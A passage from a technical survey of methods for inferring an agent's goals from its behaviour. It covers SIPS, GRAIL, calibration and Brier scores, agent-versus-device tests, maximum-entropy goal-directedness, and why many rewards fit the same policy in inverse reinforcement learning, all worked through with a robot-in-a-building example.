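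4. When a few agents hold most of the weight, replace the unlikely ones with copies of the likely ones.
5. Optionally, propose new goals and plans for some of them, so that a goal discarded too early can return.

A goal's posterior probability is the share of the total weight held by imaginary agents with that goal. Each of these agents also plans only a short way ahead, so there is no need to work out the best plan for every goal in advance.

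In the run with the wasted key, SIPS converged on the blue gem as the agent used the key. Bayesian IRL favoured the red gem throughout. Its probabilities stopped changing once no gem was reachable, because every action was then equally useless. The planner-based method gave all three gems equal probability, although it had already ruled out the red one. In another failed run, it inferred that the goal was the yellow gem because that was the only one the agent could still reach.

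Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked eight people (five, according to the supplement) to judge ten runs, six of which showed clear mistakes or failures. SIPS had a correlation of 0.89 with people's average answers, and Bayesian IRL had a correlation of 0.51.

They measured accuracy in four settings: a taxi delivering a passenger, the maze of doors, keys and gems, an agent stacking lettered blocks into a word, and an attacker targeting computer servers. The table shows results for imperfect planners three-quarters of the way through each run. Each cell shows how often the true goal ranked first, followed by the average probability it received.

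| Setting | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL, helped | Planner-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 3 goals | 67%, 0.62 | 92%, 0.79 | 79%, 0.81 | 100%, 0.53 |
| Gems, 3 goals | 70%, 0.54 | 33%, 0.33 | 75%, 0.43 | 83%, 0.64 |
| Words, 5 goals | 97%, 0.96 | 53%, 0.19 | 93%, 0.45 | 100%, 0.91 |
| Servers, 20 goals | 80%, 0.80 | 5%, 0.05 | 100%, 0.52 | 100%, 1.00 |

Ordinary Bayesian IRL did badly outside the taxi setting largely because there were too many states for its calculation to finish. The "helped" version concentrated on states from the test runs, which an observer watching live could not know in advance. The planner-based method ranked the true goal first most often in every setting, but needed up to 30 times as much computation per step as SIPS. Most of these settings rule out irreversible failures, so the table does not measure the ability Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed SIPS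 for.

These runs came from the same kind of imperfect planner that SIPS assumes, which gives SIPS an advantage, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested it on other agents. On runs by people, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79 per cent of the time in the gem maze and 73 per cent in the word task. On runs by reinforcement-learning agents with softmax policies, it did so 58 per cent of the time in the gem maze and 82 per cent in the word task. The 58 per cent is above the one in three expected from guessing, but too low to rely on in a single case.

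SIPS still needs to be given a list of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that builds the list while watching the agent. In a version of the word task, the agent could be spelling any English word that the blocks allowed, which left between 145 and 807 possible words depending on the scenario. The program proposes words that would complete the letters stacked so far, then discards those that would make the agent's moves irrational. If someone has stacked "i" on "nk", "pink" is a natural guess, but it stops being one if the next move puts "t" on top of "p".

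This method, keeping two guesses at a time, matched the answers of 100 participants slightly better than an exact calculation over every word did. The true word's probability averaged only 0.15, compared with 0.83 halfway through the runs in the earlier five-word task. The longer list accounts for only part of the difference, because the new scenarios were partly designed to mislead and the average includes early moves. But when an investigator uses a short list, some of the apparent certainty is likely to come from the list being short.

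### Learned policies and agents with habits

Recent methods replace the planner with policies learned in advance, one for each goal. GRAQL, from 2022, learns each policy as a Q-table and compares the agent's actions with the softmax policy from each table. This is close to multiplying action probabilities, as in Bayes' rule. DRACO trains neural-network policies, so it can handle continuous movements, such as a robot arm's. Both methods assume that the observed agent behaves much like one trained to reach the goal efficiently.

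An agent with a habit may prefer one of several equally short routes. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, give the example of someone who always walks to the grocery store through a park to the north. A route to the east is just as short, and it also leads toward the person's workplace. If the person sets off east, an observer who assumes only efficiency cannot tell which destination the person is heading for, but one who knows the habit infers that it is work.

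Standard tests are unlikely to reveal this problem. According to *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026), researchers mostly use Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 dataset or variations of it, which doesn't include different sequences of observations for the same goal.

GRAIL learns a policy for each goal by imitating recordings of agents pursuing it, so the policy includes their habits. It compares the action each policy would have taken with the action the observed agent took, averages the squared differences, and picks the goal with the smallest average. Elhadad and colleagues tried three ways of learning the policies. Behavioural cloning copies the recorded action in each state. GAIL trains a policy until a second program cannot distinguish its behaviour from the recordings, and AIRL does something similar while also learning a reward.

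The tests used a grid world with 9 × 9 cells. In a two-goal version of the park example, all three forms of GRAIL identified every goal correctly after seeing 20 to 40 per cent of each run. GRAQL's F1 score was between 0.3 and 0.5, no better than guessing. The F1 score combines how many of the runs toward a goal the method finds with how often it is right when it names that goal, and a perfect score is 1.

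In a second test, the agents made pointless turns before each move. The table gives the F1 scores after 30 per cent of each run.

| Agents | Goals | GRAQL | GRAIL, cloning | GRAIL, GAIL | GRAIL, AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointless turns | 2 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Pointless turns | 4 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Pointless turns | 6 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Efficient | 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
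| Efficient | 4 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Efficient | 6 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

When there were six goals and the run included pointless turns, no method scored above 0.47 from the first 10 per cent of the run. On the simulated robot arm, with four goals and noisy movements, GRAIL scored up to 0.4 higher than DRACO.

The improvement is real, but the test cases were easy. Elhadad and colleagues made up the habits, gave the same ones to the agents in the training and test runs, and used three test runs per goal in the grid world. An investigator would also need recordings of the agent, or one much like it, pursuing every goal on the list. For the car that hit a pedestrian, this would mean recordings of similar cars trying to hit pedestrians. The investigator might be able to train such cars in a simulator, as Judson and colleagues did, but their habits might not match those of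 the car in the accident.

GRAIL also returns only the best-fitting goal. Converting its scores into probabilities would require deciding how unlikely a given difference between actions is, which again amounts to choosing a rationality parameter. Elhadad and colleagues leave calibrated probabilities to future work.

*Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound* (2026) uses a learned policy to score hypotheses about several agents at once. Each hypothesis specifies which agents belong to each team and what each team's goal is, so the number of hypotheses grows quickly. Six agents in two numbered teams, with four possible goals per team, give 992 hypotheses.

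### Whether 80 per cent means four in five

A method is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, four in five of the goals to which it gives 80 per cent should be the true ones. A wrong assumption about β can break calibration. Suppose each of the three rooms is the goal of a third of the robots, and the robots act with β = 1, but the investigator assumes β = 5. When a robot turns right and then toward B, the investigator gives B a probability of 97 per cent, but B is the robot's goal only 56 per cent of the time.

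To check calibration, researchers run a method on many agents with known goals, group its answers by the probability it gave, and count how many in each group were correct. *ICMAPE* (2026) does this for a different inference task, with 10,000 trajectories. The 10,361 answers with probabilities between 0.8 and 0.9 had an average probability of 0.85, and 85 per cent of them were correct. In all ten groups, the average probability and the fraction of correct answers differed by at most 0.02.

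Studies of goal inference more often report an average that cannot show this. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025), for instance, evaluates its goal inferences by the probability given to the true goal. An average of 0.80 may come from a method that gives the true goal 0.80 every time, or from one that gives it 1 four times in five and 0 otherwise. SIPS was close to the second case in the server setting, where the standard deviation was 0.41, about as large as it can be for probabilities that average 0.80. In about a fifth of the runs, SIPS must therefore have given a wrong goal almost all the probability. A likely reason is that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left out the optional fifth step in their accuracy tests, so a goal that had lost all its imaginary agents could not regain any.

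The Brier score penalises such mistakes. It adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth, where the true goal counts as 1 and the others as 0:

$$\text{Brier}=\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2$$

For the robot's posterior of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the Brier score is 0.001 if it wanted B and 1.9 if it wanted C. A low score requires both calibration and the ability to tell goals apart, so the score alone does not establish either. A method that always gives four equally common goals 0.25 each is perfectly calibrated, but its score is 0.75.

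Ying and colleagues reported Brier scores for their model and for people watching a human and a robot cooperate to fetch one of four gems. Judging from actions alone, the model scored 0.19 at the start, 0.11 halfway and 0.00 at the end, and people scored 0.20, 0.13 and 0.00. At the start the model gave each gem a probability of 0.25, which makes the sum of squared errors 0.75, so they presumably divided the sum by four. Readers therefore have to check the scale before comparing Brier scores from different papers. *HiVAE* (2026) uses the undivided sum for a much harder problem, inferring which of 3,185 possible destinations someone is heading for.

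Anschel and Keren also use the undivided sum. On recordings of pedestrians at four intersections, WoRD ranked the right exit first 66 per cent of the time and had a Brier score of 0.25, compared with 57 per cent and 0.39 for a neural network trained to predict the exit directly. For vehicles at roundabouts, the figures were 71 per cent and 0.22 for WoRD, and 63 per cent and 0.32 for the neural network. The neural network did better in an easy simulated world where the paths separated early, with 88 per cent to WoRD's 85.

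Anschel and Keren also report how often each method gave a wrong goal a probability of at least 0.92, but these figures don't fit their definition. For pedestrians, the neural network reportedly chose the right goal 57 per cent of the time and gave a wrong goal a probability that high 51 per cent of the time, which adds up to more than 100 per cent. The Brier scores are consistent with the accuracy figures and are better evidence, but they don't show whether goals that WoRD gives a probability of 80 per cent are correct about 80 per cent of the time.

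Before relying on a posterior over a trained agent's goals, an investigator would have to make that check on similar agents trained with known rewards. Even then, the check would count a correct description of an agent's behaviour as an error if the agent's apparent goal differed from its reward.

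## Measuring whether the agent has a goal at all

In Bayesian goal inference, some goal on the list always ranks highest. Even if the observed system is a wind-up toy that turns whenever it meets a wall, the goal of reaching one particular room will fit its path better than the others. To find out whether a system has any goal, an investigator needs a description of how it would behave without one. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) uses fixed reactions to the system's surroundings for this description. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses actions chosen uniformly at random.

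### The intentional stance

Both tests build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of when it makes sense to attribute goals. We can predict a system's behaviour from its physics, which Dennett calls the physical stance, or by treating it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs and desires, which he calls the intentional stance. On his view, we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do, whether or not we find anything inside it that corresponds to the goal.

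Orseau and colleagues discuss three examples. We could say a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but this wouldn't explain why its path is a parabola, and Newton's laws predict the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The neural network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo plays well even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

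### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. They describe a "device" by how it maps inputs to outputs and an "agent" by the goal it pursues, and give each description a prior probability of one half. If $M_a$ and $M_d$ are the probabilities of the recorded actions under the agent and device models, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{record})=\frac{M_a}{M_a+M_d}$$

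Each model is an average over many possible agents or devices, because the investigator doesn't know the system's goal or its habits in advance.

The tests took place in a simulated grid, where a triangle moves in four directions among walls and four coloured balloons. A device in this world responds only to the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move, so there are 24 possible situations. The device model starts with equal probabilities for all four moves in each situation and updates them from the record. If the triangle has been in a situation $n$ times and made a certain move $k$ of those times, the model gives that move probability $(k+1)/(n+4)$ the next time.

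In this model, an agent has one of the four balloons as its goal and takes a best step toward it with probability 1 − ε. The model averages over the four goals and all error rates ε from 0 to 1. It therefore has only one error rate to learn, but it is given the map and the shortest routes.

The table's middle columns give the negative log probability of the recorded moves, so a lower number means a better prediction.

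| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles, 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | 0.00 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 1.00 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | 1.00 |
| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | 0.00 |
| Toward one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | 1.00 |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

Someone watching the triangle follow the walls might think that it wants to avoid them. Orseau and colleagues find that this impression disappears once a simple reactive rule explains the movement. But their calculation never compared that rule with the goal of avoiding walls, which was not one of the four goals it included.

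The triangle that changed direction counts as an agent only because the agent model can switch goals, with a probability that shrinks as the run goes on. Without switching, the agent model scores 92.1, and the device explanation scores better.

The random path gets a probability of 0.92 for "device", although it followed no reactive rules. Guessing each move uniformly would have scored 138.6, better than either model. A low probability of agency may therefore mean only that neither model fits.

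The posterior probability that a system is an agent also depends on the prior. The straight path is about 940 times as probable under the agent model as under the device model, but if only one in a thousand such systems were agents, the probability that a system taking that path is an agent would be just under one half.

Orseau and colleagues also sketch a version that covers every device a computer could simulate, with a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$ for a device that takes $\ell$ bits to describe. But a planner with a goal is itself a program, so the devices include every agent, with a fixed number of extra bits to describe the planner. The agent model's advantage can therefore never exceed the amount set by those extra bits. They suggest penalising devices for computing time as well. Because agents' planning time isn't penalised, everything might then look like an agent, so they propose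 a compensating penalty for agents. For a complicated system, the classification would depend partly on these choices of weights and penalties.

### The robot as agent or device

The robot in the building is either a device with one habit for each junction or an agent that wants to reach A, B or C. After one run of "right, toward B", the device model gives the two turns a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The agent model gives them 1/3 if the goal is B, 1/6 if it is C and 1/4 if it is A, which also averages 0.25, so the probability that the robot is an agent stays at 0.5. If the robot repeats the same turns, that probability rises to 0.66 after ten runs and 0.94 after a hundred.

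The probability rises slowly because two fixed turns are about as simple as one goal. The agent model has a small advantage because it has to learn only one error rate, while the device model has to learn two habits. In a building with a thousand junctions, the device model would have to learn each turn separately, so the probability of a goal would rise much faster.

A robot with the same two turns hard-wired would also score 0.94. This is a serious objection for anyone who thinks of a goal as something inside the robot, but not for Dennett, because the goal predicts both robots' behaviour equally well.

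### How much a goal improves on chance

MacDermott and colleagues' maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better a supposed goal predicts the agent's choices than uniform chance does.

A goal predicts nothing until we say how competent the agent is, so they consider every average result that some policy could achieve. For each one they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible about the agent. In an MDP, these are softmax policies $\pi_\beta$, one for each value of the rationality parameter β. The score of an agent with policy π is

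$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;E_\pi\left[\sum_t\left(\ln\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\ln\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

Here $U$ is the supposed goal, written as a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome, and $|A|$ is the number of available actions. The score is measured in nats, and a score of 1 means that the agent's choices are typically about 2.7 times as probable under the goal as under uniformly random choice. An agent that acts uniformly at random scores 0.

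To find the best β, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Work backwards from the end of the run to get the value of each action, allowing for the randomness of the agent's later choices:

$$Q_\beta(s,a)=E\left[U+\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_\beta(s',a')}\right]$$

2. Turn these values into the softmax policy $\pi_\beta$.
3. Compare the agent's average utility with that of $\pi_\beta$.
4. Raise β if the agent does better than $\pi_\beta$, and lower it if the agent does worse.

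There is only one peak, so the search can't get stuck at a lower one. If the agent is perfect, β grows without limit, but the score approaches a finite value. Because the algorithm fits β to the agent, investigators don't have to assume a value for it, as they would in Bayesian goal inference. Doubling all the utilities halves the fitted β and leaves the score unchanged.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse chooses between left and right, with cheese on one side. If it goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time, it scores 0.19 nats. If it always does, it scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

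### The robot's goal-directedness

"Right, toward B" is the only optimal policy for reaching B, so as β grows, the goal predicts both turns with certainty. Chance gives each turn a probability of one half. The robot always faces junction 1 and reaches junction 2 nine times in ten, so its score for B is 1.9 × ln 2 = 1.32 nats. The goal "B or C" predicts the turn at junction 1 but not the one at junction 2, so its score is ln 2 = 0.69 nats. The intention quotient was 1 for both targets, so MEG better shows that the narrower target explains more of the behaviour.

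| Policy | Probability of reaching B | Quotient for B | MEG for B (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, toward B | 0.81 | 1 | 1.32 |
| Fair coin at both | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Left, toward B | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Right, toward C | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Left, toward C | 0.01 | 0 | 0.76 |

For a known goal, MEG depends on the policy only through its average utility, which here is the probability of reaching B from the start. The two policies with a probability of 0.09 therefore have the same score. The quotient starts from the same quantity, but it is zero for the worst policy, while MEG is zero for a policy that does only as well as a random one. In the corridor where nine doors in ten lead to the target room, someone who picks a door at random has a MEG of 0 despite the high quotient. Someone who always picks one of the nine good doors scores only ln(10/9) = 0.11 nats, because success there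 is weak evidence of a goal.

The robot in the last row scores 0.76 even though it tries to stay out of B, because β can be negative and an agent that avoids an outcome may be as predictable as one that seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest adding a minus sign to the score when the agent does worse than random. Anyone investigating harm needs that sign, because otherwise a driver that reliably avoids pedestrians could get a high score for the goal of hitting them.

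Choices that barely matter also count fully towards MEG. On the wet floor, the best policy's chance of reaching B is only 0.2 higher than the worst policy's, yet the robot scores 1.6 × ln 2 = 1.11. It would score almost as much if the better turn improved its chances by one in a million, as long as it always took that turn. The scope of agency should therefore be reported with the score.

When only recordings are available, MacDermott and colleagues replace the expected value with an average over the recorded runs. This estimate is unbiased only if β is fixed in advance, though they describe it as unbiased. Fitting β to a short record biases the estimate upward. The robot's single run gives 2 × ln 2 = 1.39 nats. A coin-tossing robot that made the same two turns would also get 1.39 nats, although its true score is 0.

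### Unknown goals and the cliff experiments

When investigators don't have a particular goal in mind, they can take the highest MEG over a whole class of utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues used a small neural network to assign a utility to every state, and adjusted the network and β together to predict the agent's behaviour as well as possible. The search may miss the best utility function, so the result is a lower bound on the highest MEG.

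They tested both versions on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row, and wind sometimes pushes the agent toward it. The reward is 10 at the goal, −10 on a cliff square and −1 on any other square. Some agents acted optimally except for a fixed share of random moves. Others always acted optimally, but their goals covered one to four squares in each direction from the corner.

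| Agent | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% random moves | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% random moves | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% random moves | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Optimal, goal length 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal length 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal length 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal length 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues report that the score for the actual reward generally falls as the goal gets easier, because success is less impressive. The score does rise slightly from length 3 to length 4. The score for the best goal stays high because the optimal agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares predicts its path better than the actual reward does.

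An agent that makes one move in ten at random scores only 2.4 for its own reward, far lower than any of the optimal agents. This is probably because a softmax agent rarely makes serious mistakes, whereas a random move is as likely to take the agent toward the cliff as to waste a step. To allow for the occasional disaster, β has to be so low that the reward predicts little of the agent's other behaviour. The network can find a utility function under which all the mistakes are about equally bad, which would explain the score of 26.1. A low score for a suspected goal may therefore mean that the agent has the goal but makes errors that a softmax agent rarely would.

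The algorithm also has to run policies in the environment, so recordings alone are not enough. MacDermott and colleagues say it may be too slow for large problems.

### Every fixed behaviour fits some goal

All four of the robot's fixed policies get the highest possible score when the goal is unknown. For instance, "Left, toward B" is the only optimal policy for a robot that likes A most, then B, then C. Both policies that turn right score 1.32. Both that turn left score 0.76, because they rarely reach a second choice. In a building this small, the unknown-goal score only distinguishes a fixed policy from a random one.

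McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a general version in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. If the observer can choose both the system's goal and its beliefs about its surroundings, every system can be interpreted as an ideally rational agent. If the system is deterministic, there is even a goal for which its behaviour is the only optimal one. The method is to attribute to the system the belief that any departure from its actual behaviour would permanently ruin its chances. McGregor and colleagues regard this as a challenge for tests like Orseau's, which try to recognise agents from their behaviour.

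The tests meet this challenge by restricting the possible goals. Orseau and colleagues allow only four, each a balloon on a known map. MacDermott and colleagues let the investigator choose which variables the goal may depend on. They warn against including the agent's own actions, because every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward those. But if the agent's goal depends on a variable the investigator left out, its score may be misleadingly low. McGregor and colleagues accept that some interpretations are more useful than others, but their framework doesn't yet provide a way to identify them.

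Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score describes only how well an observer's model fits a system. They ask, for example, how one would distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin.

Some of their examples are less convincing. In a maze without cheese, MEG is correctly 0 for every mouse, since nothing a mouse does there is evidence about cheese. But they argue that a wandering mouse there counts as pursuing cheese, because every strategy is optimal for getting it. Their example of two mice competing for one piece is more troubling. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, so predicting either one means solving a game, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

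MacDermott and colleagues could accept much of the general conclusion, because they started from the intentional stance. The conclusion still matters for anyone using the score in an investigation, because "This driver has a goal-directedness of 12 nats" means little without the goals, the environment and the alternative used to calculate it.

### Counting the rewards a policy would serve

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that names no goal. They compare two ways of producing a policy, which are to pick one at random, or to pick a reward function at random and find a policy that is best for it. The score is the ratio

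$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{random reward})}{P(\pi\mid\text{random policy})}$$

If we give each room an independent random reward between −1 and 1, "right, toward B" is the best policy 31.7 per cent of the time. It is one of four fixed policies, so its score is 0.317 / 0.25 = 1.27. The policies that turn left score 0.73. Turning right is best for more rewards because it keeps two rooms within reach. But a robot whose only goal is to reach room A would turn left, and the measure would rate it as less goal-directed than a policy picked at random. The measure seems to reflect how many outcomes a policy keeps within reach more than how strongly it pursues any one of them.

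In larger environments, Xu and Rivera train a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of policy. If the classifier assigns probability $p$ that a policy came from a reward, the policy's score is $p/(1-p)$. They also use sparse rewards, which are zero or nearly zero almost everywhere, on the theory that earning them requires planning further ahead.

Xu and Rivera tested the classifier on 10,000 random MDPs with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy ever stayed in one state, followed by how many other states were reachable from the ones it visited. Policies with high scores stayed put less and kept more states reachable, which Xu and Rivera connect with power-seeking. The result shows that random rewards affect policies in recognisable ways, but not that these effects are what people mean by having a goal.

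### Proposals from 2026

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action*, also avoid assuming a goal, and measure five statistical features of behaviour that they take from neuroscience:

- conflict: how uncertain the action remains once the observer knows the situation
- control: how far the agent acts against cues that made the action less likely
- memory: how well past actions predict the next one
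- endogeny: how little any single event predicts the action
- complexity: how much events predict together that they don't predict separately

They expect a model-based agent, which plans with a model of the world, to score high on the last three and show strong control, and a simple reflex to score low or zero on all five. They have not yet tested these predictions.

The first feature is a problem for trained agents. Pandžić and colleagues treat conflict as a sign that the agent had real alternatives, but *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that rational pursuit of a goal tends toward deterministic behaviour. A robot that makes the same turn every time it reaches a junction has zero conflict, which counts against intention, although it has the highest possible MEG.

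These methods all assume that someone has already picked out the system to be judged. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) try to drop that assumption in *Artificial Empathy*. Their program takes the neural networks of an agent trained on one task and adjusts them to predict what happens in a scene where another agent is doing something else. The approach draws on psychological theories of empathy and rests on the idea that an agent can recognise other agents by how well variations on its own decision-making predict what they do.

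In the experiment, the program started from an agent trained to collect food on a 15 by 15 grid. It watched an agent heading for the lower left edge, together with a decoy that moved at random. The program learned to play the edge game far better than a random walk and nearly as well as the agent it had watched, so it must have detected which mover had a goal. But a random decoy is easy to tell apart from such an agent. A decoy that followed the walls would have been a better test, because it would move predictably without having a goal. The method also doesn't yet score how agent-like something is.

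### Whether an agent can intend without planning

The robot's Q-table contains values for its turns but no prediction of where a turn leads. Researchers call such an agent model-free. After training, it looks up what to do in the table. Cano Córdoba and colleagues define intention as planning toward a state of the world, and by that definition it is unclear whether this robot can intend anything.

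Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that model-free agents can act intentionally. They compare these agents with what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1, which is fast, effortless human thinking. People do many things out of habit, without deliberating, and philosophers such as Donald Davidson have held that an action doesn't need deliberation to be intentional.

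Ashton and Franklin then apply a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff, under which someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The reward function can stand in for the desire. Ashton and Franklin base the belief on training, which made the action more likely because the action had led to the result before. They admit that this may be "stretching belief too far".

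Duff also offers a test of failure, which suits the robot better. An agent intends an effect if it would consider the action a failure without it. Ashton and Franklin suggest looking for something like disappointment in agents that estimate the value of states. At junction 2, the robot's table gives the turn toward B a value of 0.9. If the robot reaches B and receives a reward of 1, the result is 0.1 better than this estimate, whether or not the floor squeaks. If it slips into C, the result is 0.9 worse. So the action fails if the robot misses B, but not if the floor doesn't squeak, and none of the behavioural scores can detect this difference. However, the test requires access to the table and the reward, and a robot that has finished training no longer makes the comparison itself.

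The main opposing argument is that a model-free agent doesn't know what its actions will lead to. Ashton and Franklin concede that it can't predict or explain the results of its actions, and conclude that we can call it intentional only when we consider it together with the environment that trained it. A critic could reply that the intention then belongs to the training process, or to the people who set it up. Criminal law has a related category, automatism, for things people do without awareness, such as actions during sleep. Ashton and Franklin note that model-free agents may be unable to act intentionally if they fall into this category.

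There is a similar dispute about animals. Rajcic and Søgaard cite the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson, who hold that an animal's approach to food is not in itself intentional, and that only strict laboratory conditions can establish whether it is.

Ashton and Franklin argue on practical grounds that the law can't do without intent. Fraud, for example, requires an intent to deceive, so fraud laws would be unenforceable against any system that we declared incapable of intent. This is a good reason to have some standard of intent for machines, but it doesn't show that model-free agents meet the ordinary standard.

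A behavioural score can settle part of this dispute by showing whether, and by how much, the goal "reach B" predicts the robot's turns better than chance or a particular set of reactive rules. If Dennett is right, nothing more is needed to decide whether the robot has the goal. But suppose a second robot has a map of the building and works out the same two turns afresh on every run. The two robots have the same policy, so the agent-versus-device test and MEG give them the same scores, however many runs we record. If intention requires a belief about where the turns lead, the second robot may be the only one that intends to reach B. To distinguish the robots, an investigator has to look inside them, or change the building and tell both robots about the change.

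## Why many goals fit the same behaviour

An investigator may have the robot's whole policy, a correct map of the building, and good reason to think that the robot always does what is best for its goal, but these aren't enough to determine the goal. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, treated this as a key issue for IRL, because many rewards can make the same policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them. An agent with that reward gets the same reward whatever it does, so every policy is optimal for it, including "right, toward B".

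Many other rewards fit too. Let a, b and c be the rewards for arriving in rooms A, B and C, and ignore discounting. Turning toward B is best at junction 2 if b ≥ c, and turning right is best at junction 1 if 0.9b + 0.1c ≥ a. A robot that gets 1 for B and 0 for the other rooms meets both conditions. So does a robot that gets −0.5 for B, −0.9 for C and −1 for A, which heads for B only because the other rooms have even lower rewards.

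Ng and Russell responded with a rule for picking one reward from the set. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes the rule as maximising the margin by which the observed actions beat the next-best ones, minus a penalty for large rewards. Suppose the robot's rewards can range from −1 to 1. With a penalty of 1 per unit of reward, the rule assigns 1 to room B and 0 to everything else. With a penalty of 0.5, it assigns 1 to both room B and junction 2, and −1 to A and C. With a penalty of 2, it assigns 0 to everything. The robot's behaviour is the same in all three cases, so the differences between the inferred goals come entirely from the penalty.

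Amin and Singh tested this kind of rule on simulated mazes of 100 squares, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. They tried over a thousand combinations of maze and penalty. Even with the best combination, the estimate for at least one square was typically off by more than 5.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. If we double all the rewards, or add the same constant to every state's reward, the agent behaves the same in every possible environment. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity representational, and compare it to counting money in cents instead of dollars. They call the rest experimental, because behaviour in some other environment could resolve it. The exception is a reward of zero in every state, which no experiment can rule out, since an agent that doesn't care what happens might do anything.

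### Moving reward along the path

Potential-based shaping changes a reward without changing which policies are best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, trace it to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues. We choose a number Φ(s), called the potential, for every state, with 0 for states where the run ends. The new reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

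$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor. For the robot, let γ be 1, and give junction 2 a potential of 0.9 and every other state a potential of 0.

| Robot arrives in | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Junction 2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Room A | 0 | 0 |
| Room B | 1 | 0.1 |
| Room C | 0 | −0.9 |

The robot receives a reward of 0.9 on entering junction 2 and loses it on leaving. A run that ends in B still earns 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, and a run that ends in A or C still earns 0. At junction 2, turning toward B is now worth 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and turning toward C is worth −0.8. The original values were 0.9 and 0.1, so the gap between the two turns is still 0.8. At junction 1, turning right is still worth 0.81 and turning left 0.09.

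The same holds for any potential, because the added terms cancel over the run, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which doesn't depend on the policy. A softmax agent's behaviour doesn't change either, since its choices depend only on the differences between action values. But an investigator who recovered the shaped reward would conclude that the robot's main goal is to reach junction 2 and that room B hardly matters.

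### What a policy leaves undetermined

Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards fit various kinds of data, assuming unlimited data and a known environment. For a softmax agent with a known rationality parameter, two rewards produce the same policy only if shaping, "redistribution" or both turn one into the other.

Redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. For example, the robot may get 1 for arriving in B, or 0.9 for turning toward B and 0.1 for turning toward C, wherever it ends up. Each turn has the same average reward in both cases, so the robot behaves the same. But in the first case its goal is to reach room B, and in the second its goal is only to turn its wheels in a certain direction. Even a very long record of the robot's behaviour in this building can't distinguish the two goals.

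The ambiguity is greater for an agent that always takes the best action. Its choices show which action is better but not by how much, so the reward for the other action could be lower by any amount. Recorded trajectories contain even less information than the policy. If turns never failed and the robot always turned left, the trajectories would contain nothing about junction 2, and we could infer only that the rewards for B and C didn't make turning right worthwhile.

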